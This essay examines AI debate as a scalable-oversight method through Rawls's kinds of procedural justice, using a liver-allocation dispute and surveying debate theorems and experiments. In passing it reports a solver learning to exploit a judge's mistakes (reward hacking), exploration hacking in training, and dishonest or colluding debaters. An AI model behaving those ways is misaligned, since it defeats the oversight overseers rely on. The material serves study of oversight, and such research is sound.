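# Pure, perfect and imperfect procedural justice as models of AI debate on values

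## Rawls's three kinds of procedure and how AI debate works

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot easily answer alone. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge, normally a human, picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* as a way for machines to learn complicated human goals and preferences, so they had questions of value in mind from the start. Researchers have since tested it mostly on questions with a known answer, in reading comprehension, mathematics or code, where an experimenter can count how often the judge picks the right side. Nobody has an answer key for a question such as whether a hospital may favour the patients who would gain the most years of life from a transplant, so it is less clear what the judge's choice is worth there.

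In *A Theory of Justice*, the American philosopher John Rawls (1971) sorted procedures into perfect, imperfect and pure, according to how a fair procedure relates to a right result. He was writing about how a society distributes income and positions, so applying his scheme to debates between AI systems extends it well beyond its original subject.

### Rawls's distinction

Rawls's three kinds of procedure differ in whether there is an independent standard for the right result and whether people can design a procedure that is sure to meet it. An independent standard is a criterion that people can define separately from the procedure and before anyone runs it. A procedure is perfect if such a standard exists and the procedure is sure to meet it. It is imperfect if a standard exists but no feasible procedure is sure to meet it. It is pure if there is no independent standard. In that case, the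 result is right because people properly carried out a fair procedure.

Rawls's example of perfect procedural justice is dividing a cake among several people, where equal shares are fair. One person cuts the cake and takes the last piece. Since the others will choose the larger pieces, the cutter can expect the smallest. Among *n* people, the smallest piece can be at most 1/*n* of the cake, and it reaches 1/*n* only when all the pieces are equal, so a cutter who wants as much cake as possible cuts equally. The procedure thus produces the result that was already defined as fair independently of it. This holds only if the cutter can cut equally and wants a large piece, conditions that Rawls mentions and sets aside. He thought perfect procedures rare, if not impossible, in cases of much practical interest.

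The guarantee also depends on the standard, so the same procedure can be perfect by one standard and imperfect by another. The entry *Procedural justice* (2015), in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, retells the example with two people and a slightly different criterion, that each person should get at least half the cake by her own estimate. Cutting and choosing guarantees that for two people. With three people who care about different parts of the cake, it can fail because the first chooser may take the only piece the second one wanted.

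A criminal trial is Rawls's example of imperfect procedural justice. The right result is to convict the defendant if and only if they committed the offence, and the facts of the case determine that result before the trial opens. Lawyers and legislators design rules of evidence to find out what happened. Rawls saw no way to write rules that always succeed, but some arrangements reach the right result more often than others, and the theory of trials compares them on this basis while respecting the law's other purposes. An innocent person may go to prison even when everybody followed the rules. Rawls calls this a miscarriage of justice and attributes it to an unlucky combination of circumstances rather than human fault. Whether a trial was properly conducted is therefore a separate question from whether it reached the right result.

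Rawls illustrates pure procedural justice with gambling. Suppose three people start with £100 each and bet against one another all evening. Rawls counts a bet as fair when its expected gain is zero, the players enter it voluntarily and no one cheats. A £10 bet on a coin toss has zero expected gain, because the chance of winning £10 equals the chance of losing it. By midnight one player may hold all £300, or each may have £100 again. No division of the money was the right one beforehand, and any division that results from fair bets is fair, provided that the players actually made those bets. The fairness of the outcome therefore depends entirely on the fair conditions, which are the circumstances that must hold for the procedure to count as fair.

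| Kind of procedure | Is there an independent standard? | Is some procedure sure to meet it? | Rawls's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Yes: equal shares | Yes | The cutter takes the last piece of cake |
| Imperfect | Yes: guilty if and only if the defendant did it | No | A criminal trial |
| Pure | No | Does not arise | A series of fair bets |

The *Lexicon* entry groups the perfect and imperfect kinds together as "impure". People value procedures of both kinds, such as a cake-cutting rule or a trial, for the results they tend to produce. With fair bets, the result is instead justified by the procedure that led to it.

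People with different moral theories can disagree about which kind of procedure they are looking at. Rawls proposed to treat the distribution of income under just institutions as a matter of pure procedure. A utilitarian judges every distribution by the net satisfaction it produces, and so must regard the same institutions as an imperfect procedure for meeting that independent standard. Someone who calls AI debate a pure or an imperfect procedure for questions of value is therefore taking a position in ethics, which they could not have derived from the debate transcripts.

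### One debate from start to finish

The protocol of a debate is the set of rules for who speaks when, for how long and with what evidence, and for how the judge decides. In the simplest version, given by Irving and colleagues, two AI systems receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won, and the winner's answer is the verdict. The game is zero-sum, meaning that any gain for one system is a loss for the other, so each does best by maximising its own chance of winning.

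The running example is a debate about where to go on holiday. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would choose it. The first debater then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, which seems to rule out Bali. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind, and resigns. The judge should not stop earlier just because they feel sure, since their answer would have changed after each of the first few statements.

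A debate of this kind leaves out nearly everything one could say about Alaska and Bali. Irving and colleagues picture all the possible arguments and replies as a tree, far too large to show to anyone, and a single debate as one path through it. If both debaters are strong, each picks the most damaging reply available at every turn, so the path is evidence about the whole tree. For the same reason, a debater may not abandon a losing answer partway through. If the first debater responds to Bali by switching from Alaska to Hawaii, the second should win, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska.

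The instructions to the judge can be as short as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Whether debate works then depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They proved results about ideal debaters facing an idealised judge, but held that experiments are needed to show whether the claim is true of actual people on a given kind of question.

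Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, ran a fuller protocol with people in all three roles. The question concerned a short story that only the debaters had read. The judge began by stating how probable each of two answers seemed. The debaters then wrote their opening statements simultaneously, and after that the judge and debaters took turns. A debater had 750 characters a turn, of which up to 250 could be verified quotations from the story. After each round the judge gave new probabilities and either ended the debate or took a small penalty to continue.

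A debater's score was log₂ *q*, where *q* is the probability that the judge finally gave to that debater's answer. The judge's score was log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the probability that the judge gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of extra rounds. Moving from 80% to 90% on the correct answer gains a judge about 0.17, so an extra round that achieves this is worth the 0.05 penalty. If a question of value has no answer key, an organiser could still reward debaters for persuasion, because their scores depend only on what the judge believes, but could not calculate the score that rewards the judge for judging well.

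In the original proposal, the debaters chose their own answers and could even agree. Michael and colleagues instead assigned one debater the correct answer and the other an incorrect one, as many later experimenters have done. This ensures that the debaters disagree, but it makes one of them argue for something false. On a question of value, the organisers can still assign opposite sides, but they cannot say which debater has the false one.

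### Two uses of debate, and the usual comparison

Irving and colleagues intended debate mainly as a training signal. Developers run many debates and reward the winner of each, to train a system whose first answer would withstand an opponent's challenge. After training, the debate is optional, and the system can answer a user's question without an opponent or a judge.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did this with mathematics problems at Google DeepMind, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. One copy of a model wrote a solution, another copy criticised it, and a weaker AI model acted as judge. The researchers sampled the judge's vote eight times and rewarded each side by its share of the votes, so a solver that won six received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. When they trained a solver without a critic, it soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and its reward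 kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy on held-out problems was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without debate and 77.3% when an answer key supplied the reward directly. The gain in peak accuracy is modest, and Kenton and colleagues put more weight on the finding that accuracy did not collapse afterwards. They chose mathematics because they could check the answers, but they list subjective value judgments and trade-offs among the tasks that most need such training.

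The other use of debate is to settle one question, which a person decides after watching the debate. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 and asked them to judge factual claims about the disease before and after three rounds of argument between two copies of GPT-4o. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a later experiment on ten scientific and technological discoveries, in which human judges improved from 41.3% to 57.6%.

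Good results in one use do not automatically carry over to the other. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, separate the two and test debate only as a source of reward labels. Training can still work with a fair number of bad verdicts if they do not all lean the same way, whereas a person deciding a single case has only one verdict to rely on. The uses also differ under Rawls's scheme. A trained system answers a new question without any debate on that question, which is awkward for anyone who thinks that a fair debate is what makes an answer right.

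Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer unopposed. Michael and colleagues introduced the comparison. Their consultant had an even chance of having to defend the wrong answer, had twice a debater's space in each round, and took questions from the judge. When people argued, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Just over half of the errors in consultancy occurred because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence, which an opponent would have had a strong reason to expose. When GPT-4 argued, the researchers found no difference between the two formats.

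Consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant has an even chance of being assigned the wrong answer, as Kenton and colleagues conceded in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). An AI adviser that is right nine times in ten would mislead far less often than a consultant told to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Elasky and colleagues removed this handicap by letting the consultant defend its own solution. Adding a critic still helped the judge tell right solutions from wrong ones in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on their measure, but made no difference in the other two. Debate thus keeps some of its advantage in a fairer comparison, but the advantage depends on which models are arguing and judging.

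All of these figures depend on an answer key. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, ran both debate and consultancy on 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, and could not measure accuracy. They instead reported which debaters won and how often. This measures persuasion, and leaves open whether there was a right answer for the judge to find.

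### A contested question: who gets the liver?

A value question is contested when people who agree on the facts still disagree about the answer, because they hold different principles or give the same principles different weight. The claims in the COVID-19 experiment were controversial but not contested in this sense, because journal articles settled which were true.

British liver allocation is a concrete case of the question of whether a hospital may rank transplant patients by the years of life they would gain. On 20 March 2018, the United Kingdom changed how it offers livers from brain-dead donors, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. Before then, livers went to transplant centres by geographic zone, and each centre ranked its own patients by estimated need, as *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United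 Kingdom* reports. A national list now ranks most patients by a Transplant Benefit Score. The score combines a statistical model of survival on the waiting list with a model of survival after a transplant, and it uses 21 facts about the recipient and seven about the donor, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*

Different rules can lead to different decisions even when everyone agrees on the facts. In an invented case, one liver is available for three patients, and everyone accepts the same forecasts. Ana would live six months without it and six years with it, Ben three years without it and twelve with it, and Carla eight years without it and fifteen with it. A hospital that goes by urgency gives the liver to Ana, who would die soonest without it. A hospital that goes by survival after the operation gives it to Carla. A hospital that goes by years gained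 gives it to Ben, who would gain nine years, compared with seven for Carla and five and a half for Ana.

The planners of the British scheme compared rules of these three types in a simulation. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that ranking by years gained reduced deaths on the waiting list and produced the most years of life across the population. This is strong evidence of the rule's effects, but it does not show that a hospital may adopt the rule, because some people think that a patient has a claim which total years of life do not capture. *Balancing equity and efficiency in kidney allocation* sets the utilitarian case for placing each donor kidney where it will last longest against a principle of equity, on which everyone who could benefit ought to have a comparable opportunity to receive one. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without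 hepatocellular carcinoma* says there is still no consensus on whether benefit should count in allocation at all. AI systems also produce answers to such questions, and Euronews' *Who deserves a transplant?* (2026) reported that these differ from the answers of human doctors.

A debate on the question might begin with one debater arguing that ranking patients by years gained saves the most years of life with the few livers available. The other replies that a patient with a second chronic illness will gain fewer years from any liver, and so may stay behind healthier candidates however long the wait. The first answers that ranking by urgency also leaves some patients to die, though different ones, and loses more years in total. The judge can check parts of this, for instance against the simulation. But after those checks, the debaters still disagree about how much a comparable chance at a liver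 should weigh against total years of life, and the judge has no outside source to consult that could settle it.

Disagreement about the question does not settle whether it has an independent standard. Irving and colleagues seem to suppose that moral questions can have one. They admit that it is easy to doubt whether debate works for complex moral questions, and they ask whether argument can move people away from moral sentiments that are "initially wrong", which makes sense only if something other than the debate makes those sentiments wrong. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Amanda Askell observe that where there is no source of truth apart from debate, no one can measure whether debate produced the correct answer. This applies in two situations. There may be a right answer about the livers that nobody can check independently, in which case a verdict can be mistaken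 without anyone being able to tell. Or there may be no right answer until a fair procedure produces one, in which case a verdict cannot be mistaken in that way.

Suppose the judge finds that the hospital may rank its patients by years gained. If debate is a perfect procedure, this verdict is certain to be right, provided the conditions of the guarantee held. If debate is an imperfect procedure, the verdict is evidence about the right answer, and the strength of that evidence depends on how reliable debate is on questions of this sort. The verdict may be wrong even if everyone followed the rules. If debate is a pure procedure, the verdict is right because a fair debate actually produced it, and the opposite verdict would have been just as right if the same fair debate had produced that instead.

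## Debate as a perfect procedure: what the proofs guarantee and what they assume

Computer scientists have proved theorems about idealised debates that come close to Rawls's perfect procedure. They treat a debate as a game with fixed rules, define the right answer mathematically, and show that under stated conditions the debater defending it can win. The mathematics does not limit the theorems to factual questions, so they are the strongest argument for treating a debate on values as a perfect procedure.

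### Human judgement as an oracle

The theorists represent human judgement by an *oracle*, O, a black box that answers small questions with yes or no. They represent the right answers by a *language*, L, the set of all questions whose correct answer is yes. A set of instructions, M, specifies how to answer a large question by consulting O on small ones, and a question belongs to L exactly when following M to the end gives the answer yes. L is therefore an independent standard in Rawls's sense, because M and O fix it before anyone debates.

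Following M to the end could take a person centuries. Debate offers a shortcut, in which a proposer states an answer and a challenger disputes it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) sets two requirements for the rules. *Completeness* means that if the correct answer is yes, an honest proposer wins against every possible challenger. *Soundness* means that if the correct answer is no, an honest challenger wins against every possible proposer. A protocol that satisfied both with certainty would be a perfect procedure for L. The judge should also need to ask O only a few questions, since each one takes up a person's time.

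The transplant question fits this model as a small tree of claims:

- The hospital may rank its patients by years of life gained.
  - Ranking by years gained saves more years of life than the other rules do.
    - The survival forecasts are accurate enough to rank patients.
    - Given those forecasts, this rule produces the most years of life.
  - No patient has a moral claim that outweighs the extra years.
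    - The patient who would die soonest has no prior claim to the liver.
    - A patient who would gain few years is not owed a comparable chance of a liver.

Suppose the proposer claims that the hospital may rank its patients this way, and supports this with two claims, each supported by two more. Each supported claim is true exactly when both claims beneath it are true. The challenger disputes one of the two middle claims, then one of the two claims beneath it, and the judge decides only whether that last claim is true. If the hospital may not rank its patients this way, at least one of the four bottom claims is false, and a challenger that can find it wins. The judge answers one question instead of four. With ten levels of subclaims and ten subclaims under each claim, the judge would answer one question instead of ten billion.

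### What optimal play can decide

In the first theorem about debate, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm, H, that runs in *polynomial time*. This means that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Working alone, such a judge can answer only fairly easy questions. If an AI system may hand it evidence to check, it can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to verify. With two debaters, the proposer wins question *q* if it has an opening statement such that, whatever the challenger replies, it has a further statement, and so on until H returns yes:

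∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

If the number of turns may also grow polynomially, then optimal play settles every question in *PSPACE*, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such question is who wins under perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns.

Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can check a large calculation. There are 25 primes up to 100. Suppose the proposer claims there are 26, with 15 up to 50 and 11 above 50. The first figure is correct, but the second should be 10, so the challenger disputes it. The proposer must then divide those 11 between 51–75 and 76–100, and at least one of the new figures must be false. After about seven halvings, the proposer is left defending a false claim about a single number, such as that 91 is prime. The judge only has to notice that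 91 is 7 × 13. The same method works for ranges far too large for anyone to count.

Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only". The theorem assumes optimal play, which no practical system achieves. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) adds that the early work assumed an AI system that could already solve the problem, and argues that research should focus on how a system learns to do this. The theorem also lets the theorist choose a judge to suit the problem, whereas the organisers of a real debate have to work with people as they are.

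People also differ from H in that nobody can read the code of human judgement. Classic theorems show how a weak computer can verify the work of a single powerful one, but they fail when the work involves consulting a black box. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras showed that competition between two debaters restores a guarantee. Under their protocols, the judge consults O a fixed number of times, however long the computation, and an honest debater needs only polynomial time even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. A person could thus check a legal contract of any length by reading a small, fixed number of its sentences. But the debaters must be able to write out the complete argument in steps that people could check by careful analysis. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) gives special conditions under which a single AI system is enough, for instance when errors in a small fraction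 of the oracle's answers would not change the result.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Writing out a complete argument is impractical for large problems, so theorists returned to debates that follow only one branch of the argument. In 2020, Beth Barnes described a weakness of these debates called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest proposer can break an easy question into subclaims so difficult that the challenger cannot tell which one is false, even when both debaters know that one of them must be.

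*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a very large number that is the product of two primes. Both debaters know from a quick test that the number is not prime. The proposer claims that it is, divides the smaller numbers into ranges, and asserts that none contains a factor. To win, the challenger must choose a range that does contain one, and no known method finds such a range in a reasonable time. The challenger picks a wrong range and loses, although it was right that the number is not prime. In a debate about livers, the proposer might similarly support a moral principle with thousands of invented cases, one of which is a counterexample that neither debater can locate.

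Their remedy, prover-estimator debate, does not require the challenger to locate the flaw. In each round the proposer breaks a claim into subclaims, and the challenger estimates how likely each is to be true. The proposer then selects one subclaim for the next round and says whether the challenger's estimate for it is too high or too low. If the proposer is right about the direction, it earns a reward in proportion to the challenger's error. The protocol measures that error by comparing the challenger's estimates from one round to the next, except in the last round, when it compares the estimate with a human answer. Suppose that one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. The challenger gives each a 90% probability of being true. The proposer will most likely select a true one, for which the estimate is off by only 0.1, and if it hides the flaw in the same way again, the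 next error is about 0.01, so a proposer that cannot locate the flaw either gains almost nothing by hiding it.

An honest proposer can still lose if its argument is too delicate, because the challenger can express slight doubt about many subclaims at once. The protocol therefore requires *stable* arguments. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim has at most an ε probability of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε probability of being wrong, where ρ is a modest number. Suppose a claim holds if most studies of a drug support it, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be mistaken to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies support the claim, a single mistake overturns it, and ρ is 50. For an argument in which every premise must be true, ρ equals the number of premises.

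If a problem has only unstable arguments, the proposer loses even when it is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, since a dishonest proposer gains nothing from instability. But a correct moral conclusion could fail because the only known argument for it is a long chain of premises that must all hold.

The guarantee against dishonest proposers holds on average over many questions. Training under these rules should produce a proposer that answers nearly all questions correctly, but the theorem does not ensure that the judge picks the right side in any particular debate. That may be good enough for training, but not for a hospital board that wants one verdict about its own patients. The proof also shows only that a suitable challenger exists. The procedure that defines this challenger consults the true answers at every step, so nobody could run it. *An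 alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) lists as an open problem whether developers can construct the debaters efficiently. An earlier version of the main theorem was also mistaken because of its definition of stability, and the version of July 2026 corrects the error.

### How many human judgements a debate needs

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits, or single yes-or-no symbols, that a judge must read to check a debate. In its method, cross-examination, the proposer writes out every step of a computation, the challenger points to one step that it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation of *s* steps, the judge reads at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits, which is about 23 for a million steps. Most of these bits identify which step to check. The paper also proves that a judge can decide a question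 of length *n* by reading a number of bits proportional to log *n* exactly when the question is in a slightly enlarged version of PSPACE. This result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and the paper leaves open how the count changes when the judge must also consult people about values.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, count consultations of O directly and do not assume that the challenger can find the flaw. The proposer breaks its claim into subclaims and says which are true. The challenger then calculates ρ for this argument, and the proposer loses at once if ρ is above an agreed limit. Otherwise, the challenger draws a subclaim at random, with higher probabilities for those that matter more to the conclusion, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If the claim was false, the challenger draws a false subclaim with probability at least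 1/ρ. After *d* rounds, a person answers the one remaining question, which exposes a false original claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ.

Suppose each claim rests on 99 studies, ρ is 4 and there are three rounds. The tree then has 99³, or 970,299, questions at the bottom. A single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false claim, so 300 repetitions with one human answer each would expose it more than 99% of the time. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better on such a tree if it treats human judgement as a black box. To be right 99% of the time in this example, the challenger and judge together would have to consult O at least 63 times, including the times the challenger consults it to predict the human answer.

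This result is closer to a perfect procedure than prover-estimator debate is. It holds for each individual question, and honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does. Some chance of error remains, but the organisers can make it as small as they like by repeating the debate. The shortcut doesn't help with the liver tree, because both premises must hold at each step, so ρ is 2. Over two rounds ρᵈ is 4, the same as the number of questions at the bottom, so the judge could just as well answer all four.

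### The cake cutter's assumptions and the debaters'

The theorems about debate depend on conditions similar to those behind Rawls's cake division, but they are much harder to take for granted than the ones Rawls could reasonably set aside.

| Dividing the cake | Deciding by debate |
|---|---|
| The cutter can cut equal pieces | An honest proposer can find the right answer and a stable argument for it |
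| The cutter wants a large piece | Each debater does its best to win, and they do not collude |
| The others can see which pieces are larger | The challenger can tell which subclaims to test |
| The cutter takes the last piece | The organisers enforce the rules and the rewards |
| Equal shares are fair | O answers the small questions correctly |

The first condition is that the debater is able to defend the right answer. A system that does not know whether the hospital may rank its patients by years gained cannot do so, however good the rules are. In less formal debates, the opponent's ability matters too. Irving and colleagues note that the debaters must be roughly equal in strength, since a much stronger one may be able to tell lies that the other cannot refute. Two copies of the same model would be equally strong, but they may share the same blind spots.

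The second condition is that participants have the motive the procedure relies on. People dividing a cake already want more of it, but developers must train a debater to try to win. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* identifies exploration hacking as a major gap here. A system that does this avoids trying certain strategies during training so that training cannot reinforce them. Its authors say they know very little about how serious the problem is or how to prevent it.

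The last row of the table matters most for questions of value. When people divide a cake, the standard of equal shares does not depend on their eyesight, and anyone who doubts that the pieces are equal can weigh them. In the formal model of debate, the right answer is whatever follows from O, but people who act as O can be wrong in consistent ways. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) warns of this in human evaluators, and experiments with human judges also suggest it.

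### A flawless debate with a mistaken judge

Suppose a patient who would gain few years from a liver is in fact owed a comparable chance of receiving one, so the hospital may not rank its patients by years gained. Suppose also that the judge would deny that such a chance is owed, and would answer the other three questions at the bottom of the tree in the proposer's favour. L contains whatever follows from the judge's answers, so it contains the claim that the hospital may use the ranking. By completeness, an honest proposer can defend that claim against any challenger. A challenger with the morally right answer therefore loses when the protocol works as designed. A cleverer challenger would lose too, because the model treats O's answers as fixed and no one can change the judge's mind.

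Arguing more carefully does not remove the problem, because the mistake is in a premise. There can also be a mistake in how the premises are combined to reach the conclusion. Li and colleagues require everyone to agree at the start on a simple rule for combining the answers to subquestions, and people must be able to check easily that the rule is valid. For the 99 studies, the rule is a majority vote. In the liver tree, it is that the hospital may rank its patients by years gained if doing so saves the most years and no patient has an outweighing claim. Someone who thinks the public must also have consented to the ranking would reject the rule itself. Irving and colleagues had already noted that debate handles several lines of evidence well when a simple operation such as addition combines them, but that it is unclear whether this works in general. Disputes about livers are often about how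 to weigh several considerations against each other.

Geoffrey Irving's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) proposed a partial remedy for mistaken answers. It assumes that O is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which ones, and lets the challenger overrule the judge on any set of questions up to that fraction. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, the proposer can win only with an argument that would still hold if O were wrong on any such set. In the liver debate, the challenger could overrule the judge's answer about comparable chances, so the proposer would need a case that did not depend on it.

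The remedy requires a figure for ε and a way of counting questions. A judge who is rarely wrong about ordinary questions may often be wrong about the strange ones that skilled debaters steer towards. In a comment on the post, the writer Wei Dai asked how anyone could verify ε by experiment when many of the questions have no known right answers. Wei Dai also suspected that a challenger could overrule every answer relevant to a single dispute, since those answers are a tiny fraction of all possible ones. Questions about who is owed a liver are certainly a tiny fraction, and a challenger with that power could defeat good arguments along with bad ones. Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes give more accurate answers, and so provide some evidence about ε. This is more promising for survival forecasts than for comparable chances, where a larger team may reproduce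 the original disagreement. In *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata warn that systematic errors by judges remain a danger for this kind of branching debate, and call for solutions.

The same debate can therefore be perfect by one standard and imperfect by another, as cutting and choosing can be with a cake. The theorems show that, given capable and motivated debaters and a stable argument, debate is nearly sure to reach the answer that follows from the judge's own answers to small questions. They do not guarantee that this answer is right about what the hospital may actually do, unless rightness consists in what people would conclude on reflection, in which case O helps to define the standard.

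The narrower guarantee is still useful to a judge who is confident about each of the small moral questions in a long argument. A debate could show them what their answers commit them to, without their having to work through the whole argument alone. But two careful judges may differ about whether a patient is owed a comparable chance of a liver. If they do, flawless debates before each of them would end in opposite verdicts. The theorems would hold for both judges and would give the hospital no reason to prefer either verdict.

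## Debate as an imperfect procedure: a moral standard the verdict can miss

If there is a right answer about the livers, and two judges reach opposite verdicts after flawless debates, one of the verdicts is wrong. Anyone who regards debate as an imperfect procedure will expect even flawless debates to end in wrong verdicts sometimes, as criminal trials do.

### A miscarriage of justice in a debate

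On this trial model, the question of whether the hospital may rank its patients by years gained has a right answer, whatever the judge decides. A utilitarian may think that total years of life decide it, while someone else thinks that each patient's claim to a comparable chance does. Both can accept that there is a right answer, and each will think the judge mistaken if the other side wins. But Rawls thought it too much to suppose that all or even most moral problems have a reasonable solution, so the trial may be a good model for some debates on values and a bad one for others.

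Suppose the ranking is impermissible, but the judge's time ran out before the decisive consideration came up. The verdict in favour of the ranking is then wrong, although the debaters did their best and the judge was unbiased. Conversely, a bribed judge may pick the right answer.

Morss disagrees with Rawls about trials, arguing that pure procedural justice better represents what people want from a criminal justice system. If Morss is right, Rawls chose a poor example of imperfect procedural justice, but the category is still valid. A blood test could illustrate it instead, because the patient either has the disease or does not, and the test is sometimes wrong.

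Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, give a formal account of how far a debate can miss. They start with a world, *w*, which contains everything relevant to a question, *q*. Both debaters know *w*, and after they have argued, the judge can run one experiment to learn something about it. The winning answer is the outcome, *o*. A function, τ, measures how far any answer deviates from the truth, and the debate error is the deviation of the outcome:

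debate error = τ(*q*, *w*, *o*)

For a yes-or-no question, τ can be 0 for the correct answer and 1 for the incorrect one. For other questions, the error can be a matter of degree. If half of the livers ought to be allocated by urgency and the winning answer is 70%, the error is 0.2. Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth-promoting if optimal play by both sides always leads to an error of zero. In Rawls's terms, such a debate would be a perfect procedure for optimal debaters.

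They then study a very simple kind of debate, in which the world is a long list of facts and each debater reveals one fact per turn and cannot lie. The judge draws the correct conclusion from whatever the debaters reveal, but will hear only a limited number of facts. Kovařík and Carey prove that if each debater has at least as many turns as there are relevant facts, the right answer wins, because either debater could reveal all of them alone. With fewer turns, the right answer is no longer guaranteed to win.

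An artificial example shows why. Suppose the answer is yes exactly when an odd number of eleven switches are on. Each switch is equally likely to be on or off, and each debater has ten turns. One debater tries to establish the truth and reveals ten switches, while the other spends all ten turns on irrelevant facts. With one switch still hidden, the judge has to put the probability of yes at 50%. The best answer for either debater is then also 50%, which is 50 percentage points from the truth. Nobody lied or broke a rule, and the judge reasoned perfectly. Moral arguments are seldom this fragile, but one further consideration can reverse them too, for example that the patients had all agreed to a different ranking.

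### What a verdict is worth as evidence

Since the verdict can be wrong, a hospital board should treat it as evidence, and Bayes' rule tells the board how much to change its mind. Suppose a board member is 80% confident that the hospital may rank its patients by years gained, which makes the odds 4 to 1 in favour. Suppose also that judges in debates of this sort pick the right side 58% of the time, whichever side that is. The judge now finds against the ranking. A judge would do so in 42% of debates if the ranking were permissible and in 58% if it were not, so the new odds are

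4 × (0.42 / 0.58) ≈ 2.9

Odds of 2.9 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 74%. The board member should be slightly less confident than before, but should still think the judge is probably wrong. The table shows how more reliable debates would affect the same person.

| How often judges pick the right side | Confidence after a verdict against | Confidence after a verdict in favour |
|---|---|---|
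| 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 58% | 74% | 85% |
| 70% | 63% | 90% |
| 90% | 31% | 97% |

A board member who is 80% confident in a view should drop below even odds after a contrary verdict only if debate is right more than 80% of the time. This also assumes that the verdict gives the board member new information. If they have already weighed every argument in the transcript, they learn only how one more person responded to it.

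An average accuracy can hide a bias towards one side. Judges might, for example, find in favour of the ranking in 96% of debates if it is permissible and in 80% if it is not. Their average accuracy, with the two cases weighted equally, is still 58%. But a verdict against the ranking is now rare and informative. It lowers the board member's confidence that the ranking is permissible from 80% to 44%, while a verdict in favour raises it only to 83%. The board therefore needs to know how often debate errs in each direction.

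A court's verdict also has a force that ordinary evidence lacks. A jailer who believes that a prisoner is innocent should not normally unlock the cell. Some philosophers argue that verdicts have this force, even when mistaken, because trials tend to reach the right result. Monaghan (2022), in *The Limits of Instrumental Proceduralism*, accepts this kind of explanation but argues that doing better than chance is not enough. Suppose a court decided cases by tossing a coin, weighted so that it gave the right result 50.01% of the time. Hardly anyone would think its verdicts legitimate. Monaghan reasons that a barely reliable procedure confers very little legitimacy if legitimacy comes in degrees, and none if it requires a threshold.

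Monaghan adds that it matters whom the mistakes harm. A legal system that is right 90% of the time may make nearly all of its errors against one minority, whose members can fairly ask why they should obey it. If debates about livers went wrong mainly at the expense of patients with a second chronic illness, high average accuracy would give those patients little reason to accept the verdicts. On this argument, a debate that is right 58% of the time can inform a hospital board but has very little claim to bind it.

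### How often debate is right about facts

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, human judges reached roughly 58% accuracy after debate on topics such as exascale computers and lab-grown embryo models. Their accuracy beforehand was only 41.3%, partly because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to begin with a false general belief about the topic. Accuracy did not improve after consultancy, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The researchers also tested whether the benefit of a debate carried over to a different claim on the same topic. Judges were right 58.4% of the time, but the margin of error ran from 49% to 67%, so this may have been chance.

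Verdicts were more accurate when the judge was confident. Among judgments that people made with at least 85% confidence after a debate, 75% were correct, though fewer than three in ten judgments reached that level of confidence. At 75% accuracy, a contrary verdict would lower the board member's confidence from 80% to 57%. The researchers wrote the true and false claims themselves and did not have experts in each field verify them, which is one weakness of the experiment.

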